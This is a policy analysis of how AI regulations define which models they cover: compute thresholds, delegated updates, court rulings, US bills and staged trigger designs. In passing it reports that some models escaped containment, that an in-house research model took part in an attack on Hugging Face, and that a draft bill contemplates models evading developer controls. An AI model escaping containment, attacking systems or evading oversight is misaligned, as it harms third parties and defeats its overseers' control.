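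The European Commission's guidelines weigh heavily against classifying ESM3 as a general-purpose AI model. ESM3 fails their usual test because it generates proteins rather than language, images or video, and the guidelines give models trained specifically for physical systems as an example of what falls outside the definition. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that each case needs its own assessment, but it plans to base its enforcement on them.

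Despite its title, the paper concludes that the Act doesn't appear to meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. It argues that the Commission *should* cover the model and could do so by reading "generality" more broadly. A provider would have good grounds to challenge such a decision, since it would contradict the Commission's own guidelines. The gap is still serious for a safety burden. Under the annex, the Commission is supposed to consider biological sequences, but the guidelines exclude most models that produce them before the annex is applied.

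### What the Commission has done so far

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members on 1 June. They advise on model classification, among other subjects, and nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. The members include Marius Hobbhahn, whose proposal for combining benchmarks would give the Commission a way to measure high-impact capabilities.

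Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties, so the AI Office must already have a working view of which companies have such models.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies to its requests for information from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. It didn't name them, and receiving a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law. Arab48 also notes that providers have a transition period for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

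The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, written with the panel's help, about their recent safety incidents. It asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment and whether any had affected the EU. On 23 November, the panel met in person for the first time. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes discussions about evaluations, loss of control and several kinds of misuse, but mentions no alert or decision on classification.

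Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. By early December 2026, it had apparently not published this list, announced a designation or reported the result of a rebuttal. The Commission does have a channel for notifications and reassessment requests, which providers may have used without the public knowing.

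Without the list, outsiders can't check whether companies are reporting their models. Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably passed the threshold by about mid-2025. With the list, researchers could ask why any of those still on the EU market were missing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify compute use and test results.

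### What the platform cases suggest

No rebuttal under the AI Act is public, so the best guide to how a court might treat one comes from the EU's Digital Markets Act. That law places extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach customers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes thresholds that include 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company above these thresholds can still present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is an exception, and Article 52 of the AI Act uses the same phrase.

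ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, tried to rebut the presumptions in 2023. It argued that its high market value came mainly from its business in China, and that TikTok was a challenger whose users also used larger networks. The Commission designated it anyway, and the EU's General Court dismissed ByteDance's challenge in July 2024. The court held that a company must call the presumptions into question with a high degree of plausibility. It found that ByteDance's market value still showed its financial capacity, and that TikTok had quickly grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram in the EU.

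Showing that it was smaller than the market leaders was therefore not enough for ByteDance. Similar evidence might help an AI developer more, because test results showing that its model was well behind the leading ones would bear directly on the legal question.

Rebuttals can succeed under the Digital Markets Act. In 2023, the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser passed the thresholds but were not important gateways to customers. If a company raises serious doubts but doesn't settle the matter, the Commission can also open a market investigation. The AI Act has no equivalent stage for a promising but incomplete rebuttal, so the quality of the provider's first submission matters more. Platform companies had years of data about services already in use, while an AI developer may have to argue its case before training begins.

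The online fashion retailer Zalando disputed how the Commission had counted its users under the Digital Services Act. That law's threshold of 45 million monthly users is the legal test, not a presumption, so a company gains nothing by arguing that its platform is harmless. Zalando sells both its own goods and other sellers' goods, and only the second activity makes it an online platform. It had more than 83 million monthly users but estimated, from the other sellers' share of sales, that only about 31 million of them counted toward the threshold.

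The General Court ruled against Zalando in September 2025. It held that the Commission could count all 83 million of Zalando's users because the company couldn't tell which of them had seen other sellers' listings.

Courts might take a similar approach to compute records. Suppose a developer's chips performed 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and it claims that 40% of them went into failed experiments that don't count. If it can prove this from its records, the total is 7.8 × 10^24 and the presumption doesn't apply. If it can't separate the experiments from the training run, the Commission could argue that all the operations count. ByteDance appealed its judgment and Zalando said it would too, so the Court of Justice has the final say on both approaches.

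## Updating coverage without new legislation

The EU's legislators wrote the threshold of 10^25 FLOP into the AI Act, but they also gave the Commission the power to change it. Lawmakers have six main devices for keeping coverage up to date, which differ in speed and in who can stop a change:

| Device | Who acts | How fast | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act (EU) | The European Commission | Preparation, then usually three to six months for objections | The European Parliament or the Council, each acting alone |
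| Agency rulemaking (US) | A government agency | Often a year or more | Courts, or Congress by passing a resolution that the president signs |
| Automatic formula | An official who does the arithmetic | Almost immediately | The legislature, by changing the formula |
| Scheduled review | The body that writes the review | On a fixed date, but the review alone changes nothing | Whoever has to act on the findings |
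| Expiry date | The legislature, which must renew the rule | On a fixed date | Either chamber, by refusing to renew |
| Case-by-case designation | The regulator | Weeks or months for each model | The developer, by winning in court |

Designation extends coverage to one model at a time without changing the general rule. It suits an unusual model, but it would be a slow way to correct a threshold that misclassifies dozens.

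### The EU's delegated powers

A delegated act is a rule by which the European Commission amends parts of an EU law, using a power that law grants it. The EU treaties allow this only for the law's non-essential elements.

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds for models with systemic risk "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. The duty has no deadline, so it would be hard to prove that the Commission had broken it. The article gives two examples of developments that might justify a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it.

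The Commission can also use this power to supplement the benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities. It could therefore add a capability test to the compute threshold without new legislation. Removing the compute presumption would probably need an amendment to the Act.

Article 7 lets the Commission add or modify uses in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), any added or modified use must fall within one of the annex's eight fields and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Software that recommends which pupils a school should expel could qualify, because education is one of the fields. A chatbot sold as a companion for lonely adults seems to fit none of them, so the Commission could not add it, however harmful it proved.

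To remove a use from the list, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection. Article 51(3) sets no such conditions for raising the compute threshold.

Article 97 sets out the procedure for delegated acts, which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended in July:

1. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council.
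2. Each of them has three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.
3. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so earlier if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

The Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act but cannot rewrite it. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, although acts already in force remain valid. The power over the compute threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024. It then renews automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the period ends.

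If training runs kept growing at their recent rate, the largest would roughly double in size during a six-month objection period. That growth is small compared with the existing gap, since the largest known run is already fifty times the threshold, so the procedure does not explain why the threshold hasn't changed.

### The dispute over 10^25

In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. A tenfold increase, to 10^26 FLOP, would probably have exempted every European developer, at least for a time. The only models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list with estimated training compute above that level came from the American companies xAI and Anthropic.

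Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a way for providers to rebut the presumption. Providers could already do this in some form, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Allowing rebuttal makes a low threshold less burdensome, because a provider wrongly covered can contest its coverage, but it does not address dangerous models below the threshold.

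The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025. According to Bertuzzi, it preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules. That effort produced the Digital Omnibus, which contains more than forty amendments to the AI Act but does not change the compute threshold.

LexisNexis reported that the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but gave less weight to the criteria for systemic risk. In April the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi. By October 2026 it had apparently not published even a draft act to change the threshold, which remains 10^25 FLOP nearly three years after negotiators agreed on it.

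### A review every six months

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, proposes that the enforcement authority review the threshold twice a year with help from technical experts. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient training has become. New developments could prompt an extra review.

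The first consideration is mostly the regulator's capacity. If it can examine 15 models thoroughly but the threshold covers 60, either the threshold must rise or the examinations must become less thorough. Erben and colleagues also think society may adapt to some abilities. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once defenders have used similar models to repair most of them. That would justify a higher threshold, but only if someone had confirmed the repairs.

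Measuring efficiency properly would require ablation studies, in which researchers train a model with and without a technique and compare the results. Most researchers can't afford these studies, so Erben and colleagues suggest that the enforcement authorities might pay for them.

They also consider a formula that ties the threshold to the largest known training run or to the trend in frontier models. The trend is more robust. If one company trained a model ten times larger than any before it, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would rise tenfold, while one based on the trend across many models would move much less.

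Twice-yearly reviews fit awkwardly with the objection period in Article 97. If the Commission adopted a new threshold in February after a January review, the full period would last until August, after the July review had begun. The reviews could still be useful if most led to no change. For example, the Commission could commit to changing the threshold only when the number of covered models had moved outside a published range.

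### What scheduled reviews have produced

The AI Act already requires reviews of its other parts. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must consider every year whether to amend the list of high-risk uses. It must also consider by August 2028 whether the annex containing that list needs new fields, and review the whole Act by August 2029. None of these duties specifically mentions the compute threshold. Article 97 separately requires a report on the Commission's delegated powers nine months before their five-year term ends, or by about November 2028.

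The Commission published its first annual review of the high-risk list in May 2026. Many member states had told it in May and June 2025 that they saw no need to change the list, mainly because the duties did not apply yet and the guidelines were unfinished.

One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. The European Commission thought other EU laws covered the risk sufficiently and marked the issue for further monitoring. Banning such systems under the AI Act would require new legislation in any case. A scheduled review makes officials collect evidence but does not require them to act on it, and they have good reason to wait in a law's early years.

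### American update clauses

An executive order avoids the wait for Congress, but the next president can revoke it immediately. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to define which models and computing clusters had to be reported, and to update the definition regularly. The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024, more than ten months after the order, and kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

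California's SB 1047 would have let a state agency change which models were covered. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency would have set the compute threshold by regulation, subject to a new board's approval. The original figure would have stayed in force until the agency acted. The agency could not have changed the other condition, a training cost of $100 million, which the bill adjusted for inflation every year. Inflation was the wrong measure to use because consumer prices usually rise while the price of computing falls. The cost threshold would have risen as training runs became cheaper, and both changes would have reduced coverage.

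SB 53, which replaced the vetoed bill, returned the power to the legislature. By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Only the legislature can enact the recommendations, so if the department found that dangerous models were being trained below 10^26 FLOP, their developers would remain exempt until a new bill became law.

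The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, also sets its initial threshold at 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but Congress would have to approve it. This is close to requiring a new statute, although legislators would start with a finished text and an expert agency's reasons for it.

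The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 deals mainly with halting individual models. BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, relaying a report by Politico, says officials could seek a halt only if the danger came from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model evading its developer's controls. If researchers discovered a different route to mass casualties, officials could not seek a halt for that reason unless Congress had given them a way to extend the list. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, so California's annual recommendations would lose much of their purpose.

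### How US courts limit these powers

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give away its power to make laws, but it can let an agency fill in the details if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court last struck down federal statutes on this ground in 1935, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it again upheld a broad delegation. Congress could very probably let an agency choose the compute threshold if the statute named the harms to prevent and the evidence to consider.

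The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. Suppose a statute allowed "technical updates" to a threshold of 10^26, and the agency lowered it to 10^23. Hundreds more models would need safety cases before release, and a court might well decide that Congress had not clearly authorised such a large change.

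*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. If Congress required safety cases for "frontier models" without defining the term, judges would decide for themselves what it meant. But if Congress expressly told the agency to define the term, a court would mainly check that the agency had stayed within its limits and given proper reasons. Drafters who want a flexible threshold should therefore state that the agency may change both the threshold's value and what it measures, and specify the limits on those changes.

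These decisions make it harder for an agency to expand the set of covered models than to shrink it, because loosening a rule seldom involves claiming new power. The agency must still justify the change. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the repeal of a car safety requirement because the agency had not adequately explained it. State courts review state agencies under their own versions of these rules.

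Congress also cannot copy the EU's arrangement, in which the Parliament can stop a delegated act by itself. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber may not veto an agency's decision. To overturn a new threshold, both chambers would have to pass a resolution and then either get the president's signature or override a veto. An American agency with a clear power to update coverage is therefore harder for legislators to stop than the European Commission.

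### Export limits on computers

US export controls have tested adjustable computing thresholds over several decades. In the 1990s, the government restricted sales of fast computers according to their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996, it sorted countries into tiers. In the tier that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, the limit above which an exporter needed a licence depended on whether the buyer was civilian or military. Presidents Clinton and Bush raised these limits five times in six years:

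| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The military limit rose 95-fold, an average of slightly more than doubling each year. But it stayed the same for three and a half years, and then all five increases came within two and a half years.

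Congress caused part of the delay. In 1997, it required exporters to notify the government before selling these countries any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. The president could raise that limit, but the change took effect only 180 days after he reported his reasons to Congress. The increase announced in July 1999 therefore did not apply to the notice rule until January 2000. In the meantime, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded the old limit. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

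Officials eventually kept pace with the market by raising the limits as faster computers became common. A computer that could help design a nuclear weapon in 1996 was just as useful for that purpose in 2002, but it had become too common to control. Limits on individual machines also did little to stop buyers from linking many smaller ones together. In 2002, Congress's auditors concluded that the government needed a more thorough analysis to justify its changes to the limits. The Commerce Department did not replace MTOPS with a different measure of speed until 2006, so changing the measure took much longer than changing the number.

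Later controls on AI chips show that an agency can also tighten a threshold. In October 2022, the department restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, whose slower connections kept it outside the rule. A year later, the department removed connection speed from the test, which brought the A800 under the controls. It could move this quickly partly because export rules are largely exempt from the usual duty to consult the public first. A domestic safety rule would normally have to go through that consultation.

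The statute behind the export controls also had an expiry date. It lapsed in 1994 because Congress had not renewed it, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls going for most of the next 24 years. Emergency powers might not be available to sustain an affirmative safety burden. If its statute expired while Congress was deadlocked, developers could release dangerous models without proving them safe, even though Congress had not voted to allow it.

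### Safeguards on the power to update

The EU's record does not clearly support the usual argument for flexible powers, which is that legislatures are too slow. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the legislature adopted it less than eight months later, in July 2026, as the original August deadline for high-risk systems approached. Over a longer period, the Commission left the compute threshold unchanged, although it could have acted alone. A power to update coverage is of little use without a deadline for using it.

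Flexibility also makes planning harder for developers, who may plan a large training run up to a year ahead. A threshold that can change every six months might change twice before training starts. A fixed notice period before each change would help, and the regulator could still designate a dangerous model that appeared during that period.

Accountability is a more serious concern, because choosing a threshold is partly a political decision. When France and Germany ask for a higher threshold to help local companies, they are weighing industrial policy against safety, and voters cannot easily remove the officials who decide. A legislature can keep the main choices for itself by stating in the statute which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable, leaving the regulator to choose the threshold that best serves those aims.

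Updates may also tend to loosen a rule. Companies that would benefit from a higher threshold know it and can pay lobbyists, whereas people do not know in advance whether a model the rule misses might harm them. All five changes to the computer limits were increases. The recent amendments to the AI Act give the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify where product laws allow lighter duties on high-risk systems, but its duty to update the compute threshold still has no deadline. However, the lighter duties must not reduce overall protection, and the 2023 changes to the chip rules show that updates can also tighten a rule.

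A statute can reduce this risk by requiring the regulator to publish its criteria in advance and decide by a fixed date after each review, even if it decides to change nothing. The regulator would also have to give its reasons in a form that outsiders can check. Before raising a compute threshold, for example, it could list the models that would no longer be covered, with their results on tests of dangerous abilities. If 3 of the 20 models on that list could help a novice build a biological weapon, the regulator would have to explain why it no longer needed safety cases for models like those 3.

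The statute also has to settle what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. SB 1047 would have kept the existing threshold, but a fixed threshold still changes coverage, because each year it covers more ordinary models and misses more of the efficient ones. A legislature worried mainly about missing dangerous models could let a proposed decrease take effect if the regulator missed the deadline, but keep the existing threshold if the proposal was an increase. Article 7 of the AI Act already favours protection in a similar way, since the Commission has to show more to remove a high-risk use than to add one.

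## Combining triggers into one test

A threshold measures only one fact about a system, even if a regulator updates it on time. Many laws and bills therefore use several triggers, and how a drafter joins them can matter as much as the threshold values. A law that joins its triggers with "or" covers any system that meets at least one of them, while joining them with "and" limits coverage to systems that meet them all. A law can also start with a trigger that is easy to check and require a closer review of the systems that meet it.

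### Any, all, or one after another

Suppose two triggers each cover 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are unrelated (all the figures are invented):

| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 80% | 20% |
| Either trigger is enough | 96% | 36% |
| Both triggers required | 64% | 4% |
| Low first line, then a test | 86% | 5% |

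Accepting either trigger reduces under-inclusion and increases over-inclusion, and requiring both does the reverse. In the last row, the first threshold is low enough to cover 95% of dangerous models, and it also covers half of the harmless ones. A test then flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless models that crossed the threshold. This rule still requires a model to meet both conditions, but it misses far fewer dangerous models because the first step takes little effort and its threshold can be set low. Dangerous models below that threshold are still missed, because they never reach the test.

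Combining triggers helps less when they err in the same cases, as real triggers often do. Under SB 1047, a fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. Both conditions measure the size of the change, so both would miss a cheap modification that removed the model's refusals.

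A 2024 Senate bill shows how "and" can cancel a useful trigger. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) covered a model only if it met three conditions:

- Its training took more than 10^26 operations.
- It was general-purpose, or its developer designed it to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, nuclear or radioactive materials, or cyber capabilities.
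- Users in the United States could access it.

The second condition seems to include specialised biological models. But ESM3, the protein model, used only about a hundredth of the compute that the first condition requires, so it would be exempt.

Developers of covered models would have had to run a government-designed evaluation and submit the results before deployment. A Commerce Department official could then have spent up to 90 days on a review and prohibited deployment if the risks were not sufficiently mitigated. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

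### The Center for AI Policy's permit bill

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 joins several triggers to a much heavier burden. It is a model bill, a draft offered to legislators, from the Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) presents it as a comprehensive framework for advanced AI. The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, goes through the bill section by section and describes four tiers:

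| Level of concern | What puts a system there | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A final training run of less than 10^24 FLOP | Nothing |
| Medium | A final training run of at least 10^24 FLOP | Register the training plan and test the system every month |
| High | An ability that could pose major security risks, or abilities at or very near the frontier | Get permits |
| Extremely high | The new agency decides within 12 months | The agency sets deployment requirements within 30 months |

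A medium-concern system that scores 80% on any listed benchmark counts as high-concern, so its developer must stop training and report to the agency. Developers have to run these tests based on their system's compute, and the results help determine whether they need a permit.

Under the bill, a high-concern system needs separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and deployment. Developers have to explain why the system's intended capabilities are safe when they apply to train it, and give evidence that it is robustly aligned under plausible conditions when they apply to deploy it. Three randomly chosen officials decide within 60 days. This is an affirmative safety burden, because a developer who fails to persuade them may not proceed. But the bill lets the agency set most of the standard of proof and consider the applicant's reputation, which worries thezvi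 because officials could favour insiders.

The bill's "fast track" lets some applicants use a form of less than two pages. Its examples include self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. After a critic complained that the bill would regulate weather models, the Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* replied that the bill explicitly exempts them, but thezvi describes the fast track as a shorter application rather than a complete exemption.

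The fast track also depends on what a system is for, but a specialised system can have wider abilities. Jules Robins, a reader quoted by thezvi, suggests that a model built to forecast supply and demand might have to learn to predict events all over the world to do it very well. A short capability test would be a safer condition for the fast track than the developer's description of the product.

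The administrator must review the thresholds for high concern by 1 September each year and correct any that are inadequate. As thezvi points out, the bill doesn't require the administrator to check whether each threshold is still necessary, so the reviews would tend to tighten the rules. The 80% trigger would also cover more ordinary models as scores rose, and adding benchmarks could only widen coverage because one high score is enough.

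The Center's 2025 successor proposal, the Responsible AI Act, has a much narrower scope. It exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who make narrow AI (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Other developers would need independent auditors to certify their safeguards before a federal office could issue a deployment permit, and the office could require more safeguards before issuing one.

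At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion pays for about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 700 times the first bill's threshold for monthly testing. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because one measures a developer's spending and the other a single training run. Still, the new bill is much less over-inclusive. It would probably exempt DeepSeek-V3, whose training would cost about $5 million at that price, and ESM3.

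### The same triggers with lighter duties

Most American laws and bills that combine triggers don't require a developer to prove that its model is safe. The duties in California's SB 53 grow with compute and revenue, but the law sets no standard that a developer's published documents must meet (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). A developer could therefore comply by accurately describing weak precautions.

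The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2026 House draft, would require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed organisation to audit their compliance with the transparency rules, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the draft does not require government approval before deployment. The FRONTIER Act, another House proposal, goes further by having licensed reviewers assess whether a very large developer's framework and precautions are adequate to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the text published by the Office of Rep. Trahan.

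Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) covers developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who also meet either a revenue condition ($500 million) or a research-spending condition ($1 billion). An agency would review these criteria at least annually, and a capability threshold might be added later. Under one option, the agency could seek to block a developer's further models if a required evaluation was missing or found a significant risk of catastrophe. A lack of evidence could therefore keep a model off the market, but the developer would not have to convince the agency that the risk was low. OpenAI's blueprint is weaker on this point because, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes, its evaluator cannot block deployment.

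The opposite problem, a veto with no stated trigger, may already exist. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, claimed in August that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria. If so, a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model will be stopped.

### Seven systems and six triggers

The next table applies all six triggers to seven systems. A system meets the compute trigger if it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and a company counts as large if it meets either of Anthropic's financial conditions. The users column applies the EU presumption of 10,000 registered business users. Lawmakers could choose a very different figure, such as the average of 25 million monthly US users in a draft statute by Ball.

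The hiring tool is the CV-scoring software discussed under field of use, and the in-house model is the OpenAI research model involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The small firm is a startup whose agent books and pays for travel without asking.

| System | Compute | Dangerous ability | Listed field of use | Acts without approval | Large company | Many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
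| GPT-6 Astra, a closed frontier model | Unpublished, very probably yes | Yes, OpenAI's Critical cyber level | No | Depends on the product | Yes | Very probably |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No, 3.3 × 10^24 | Unknown | No | Depends on the user | Unknown | Unknown |
| ESM3, largest version | No, about 10^24 | Disputed, no experiment | No | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hiring tool | No | No | Yes | No, a recruiter decides | Unknown | Unknown |
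| Driverless taxi | Unknown | No | Yes, as a regulated product | Yes | Depends on the owner | Unknown |
| In-house research model | Unknown | Yes, shown by the attack | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small firm's travel agent | Probably, but another firm trained the model | Unknown | No | Yes | No | Unknown |

If a law required all six triggers, it would cover none of these systems, because every row contains a clear "no". If any one trigger were enough, it would cover five, including the travel agent, whose worst mistake may be buying the wrong expensive ticket. That version would leave DeepSeek-V3 and ESM3 undecided, mainly because nobody has established what they can do. These two cases are the best argument for requiring tests well below 10^25 FLOP.

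Requiring both high compute and a large company, as the three state laws do for their heaviest duties, would probably select only Astra and the in-house model. That is reasonable for a law about the leading laboratories, but it also leaves out DeepSeek's later models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) uses these as its example of models that fall below California's compute threshold but may still carry risk.

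The hiring tool and the taxi do not meet the capability test but can still do serious harm. Averaging all six columns into one score would hide this. The hiring tool might score one out of six, even though its single "yes" is the only answer that matters for a rejected applicant.

### A staged design

The table suggests a design in which cheap facts decide who has to test, and more informative ones decide who owes a full safety case:

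1. A developer notifies the regulator and runs a short set of tests if it plans a training run above a low compute line, such as 10^24 FLOP, or if it is a large AI company. The company trigger also covers its in-house models, and the tests take place in a secure setting before anyone gives the model tools.
2. The developer owes a full safety case if the tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability. A provider also owes one if its system has a listed high-risk use, or can take consequential actions without approval.
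3. The regulator can designate any other system, after giving reasons and hearing the developer's reply.

The use and autonomy triggers have to apply whether or not a system meets the first step. Otherwise the hiring tool would be exempt, because it takes little compute and its maker may be small. The evidence should also match the trigger, so the hiring tool's safety case would cover unfair rejections and the taxi's would cover crashes. For the taxi, the regulator could accept the safety case that transport law already requires.

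Under this design, Astra and the in-house model would need full safety cases. DeepSeek-V3 and the largest version of ESM3, which is barely above the line, would need only testing unless the results raised concerns. The small version of ESM3 is far below the line, so it would be covered only if it were designated. The travel startup would have to show that its spending limits and other controls work. If the agent could spend only a small amount, its actions might not be consequential enough to require a safety case.

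Capability tests alone cannot determine how risky a system is, because the same capability poses different risks in different settings. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that risk tiers should also consider how capabilities might become threats once a system is deployed. That supports keeping autonomy and use in the second step.

Heim and Koessler propose a simpler combination in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They would pair compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers to catch the most widely used.

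### What the stages cost

The most obvious drawback of combining triggers is complexity. A developer has to track its compute, its finances, its test results and what its product may do, and lawyers can dispute each definition.

The stages also take time. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, a developer that applied for its four permits one after another could wait 240 days even if every panel met its 60-day limit. The Senate bill allowed 90 days each for a first review, a second review and an appeal, or 270 days in all.

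The regulator needs staff to check the tests and review the safety cases. Suppose 300 models a year cross the low line, each test takes two staff-weeks to check, and 15 models need safety cases that take 100 staff-weeks each to review (again, invented numbers). At 46 working weeks a year, the regulator needs about 46 specialists. Reviewing full safety cases for all 300 models would take about 650, more than the few hundred people who did such work worldwide at the start of 2026. A staged system therefore needs far fewer staff than a heavy burden at the same low line, but more than a high line that covers 15 models.

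The most serious drawback is dependence on the tests, since a developer whose system scored low would not have to make a safety case. The Center's 2024 bill made sabotaging a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny a misdemeanour, which thezvi considers too lenient. Independent testing would help, but Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

### The case for one line

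*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a regime based on a single compute threshold could develop. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they might have to submit a structured case that a run was acceptably safe, and eventually get approval before training and again before release. The threshold would rise over time so that it affected only a small number of systems.

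A single compute threshold gives early warning, as any compute threshold does, and a developer cannot escape it by doing badly on a test. The regulator also deals with only a few companies, and Belfield estimates that each carries out a training run above the threshold only once or twice a year.

Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more compute, and accepts that the proposal would be much less attractive if better algorithms or distributed training changed that. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) also cites gains in training efficiency as a reason to doubt that definitions based on compute will last.

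A single threshold at 10^25 FLOP would cover Astra and probably the in-house model. It would miss the hiring tool and perhaps the taxi, but employment and transport laws can deal with those. Its main failure is that nobody would have to find out whether models like DeepSeek-V3 and ESM3 are dangerous. If a regulator has no staff who can run or check tests, a single threshold may still be better than a staged system that exempts dangerous models because of unreliable test results.

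A lawmaker could combine the two approaches by setting two compute thresholds. Developers would have to submit a full safety case for every general-purpose model above 10^26 FLOP, whatever its test results. Between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, they would have to submit one only if the model's test results triggered the requirement. Some developers would have to prepare unnecessary safety cases for harmless large models. But a flawed or manipulated test could no longer exempt the largest models, and the regulator could compare test results with full safety cases to learn how often the tests were wrong.
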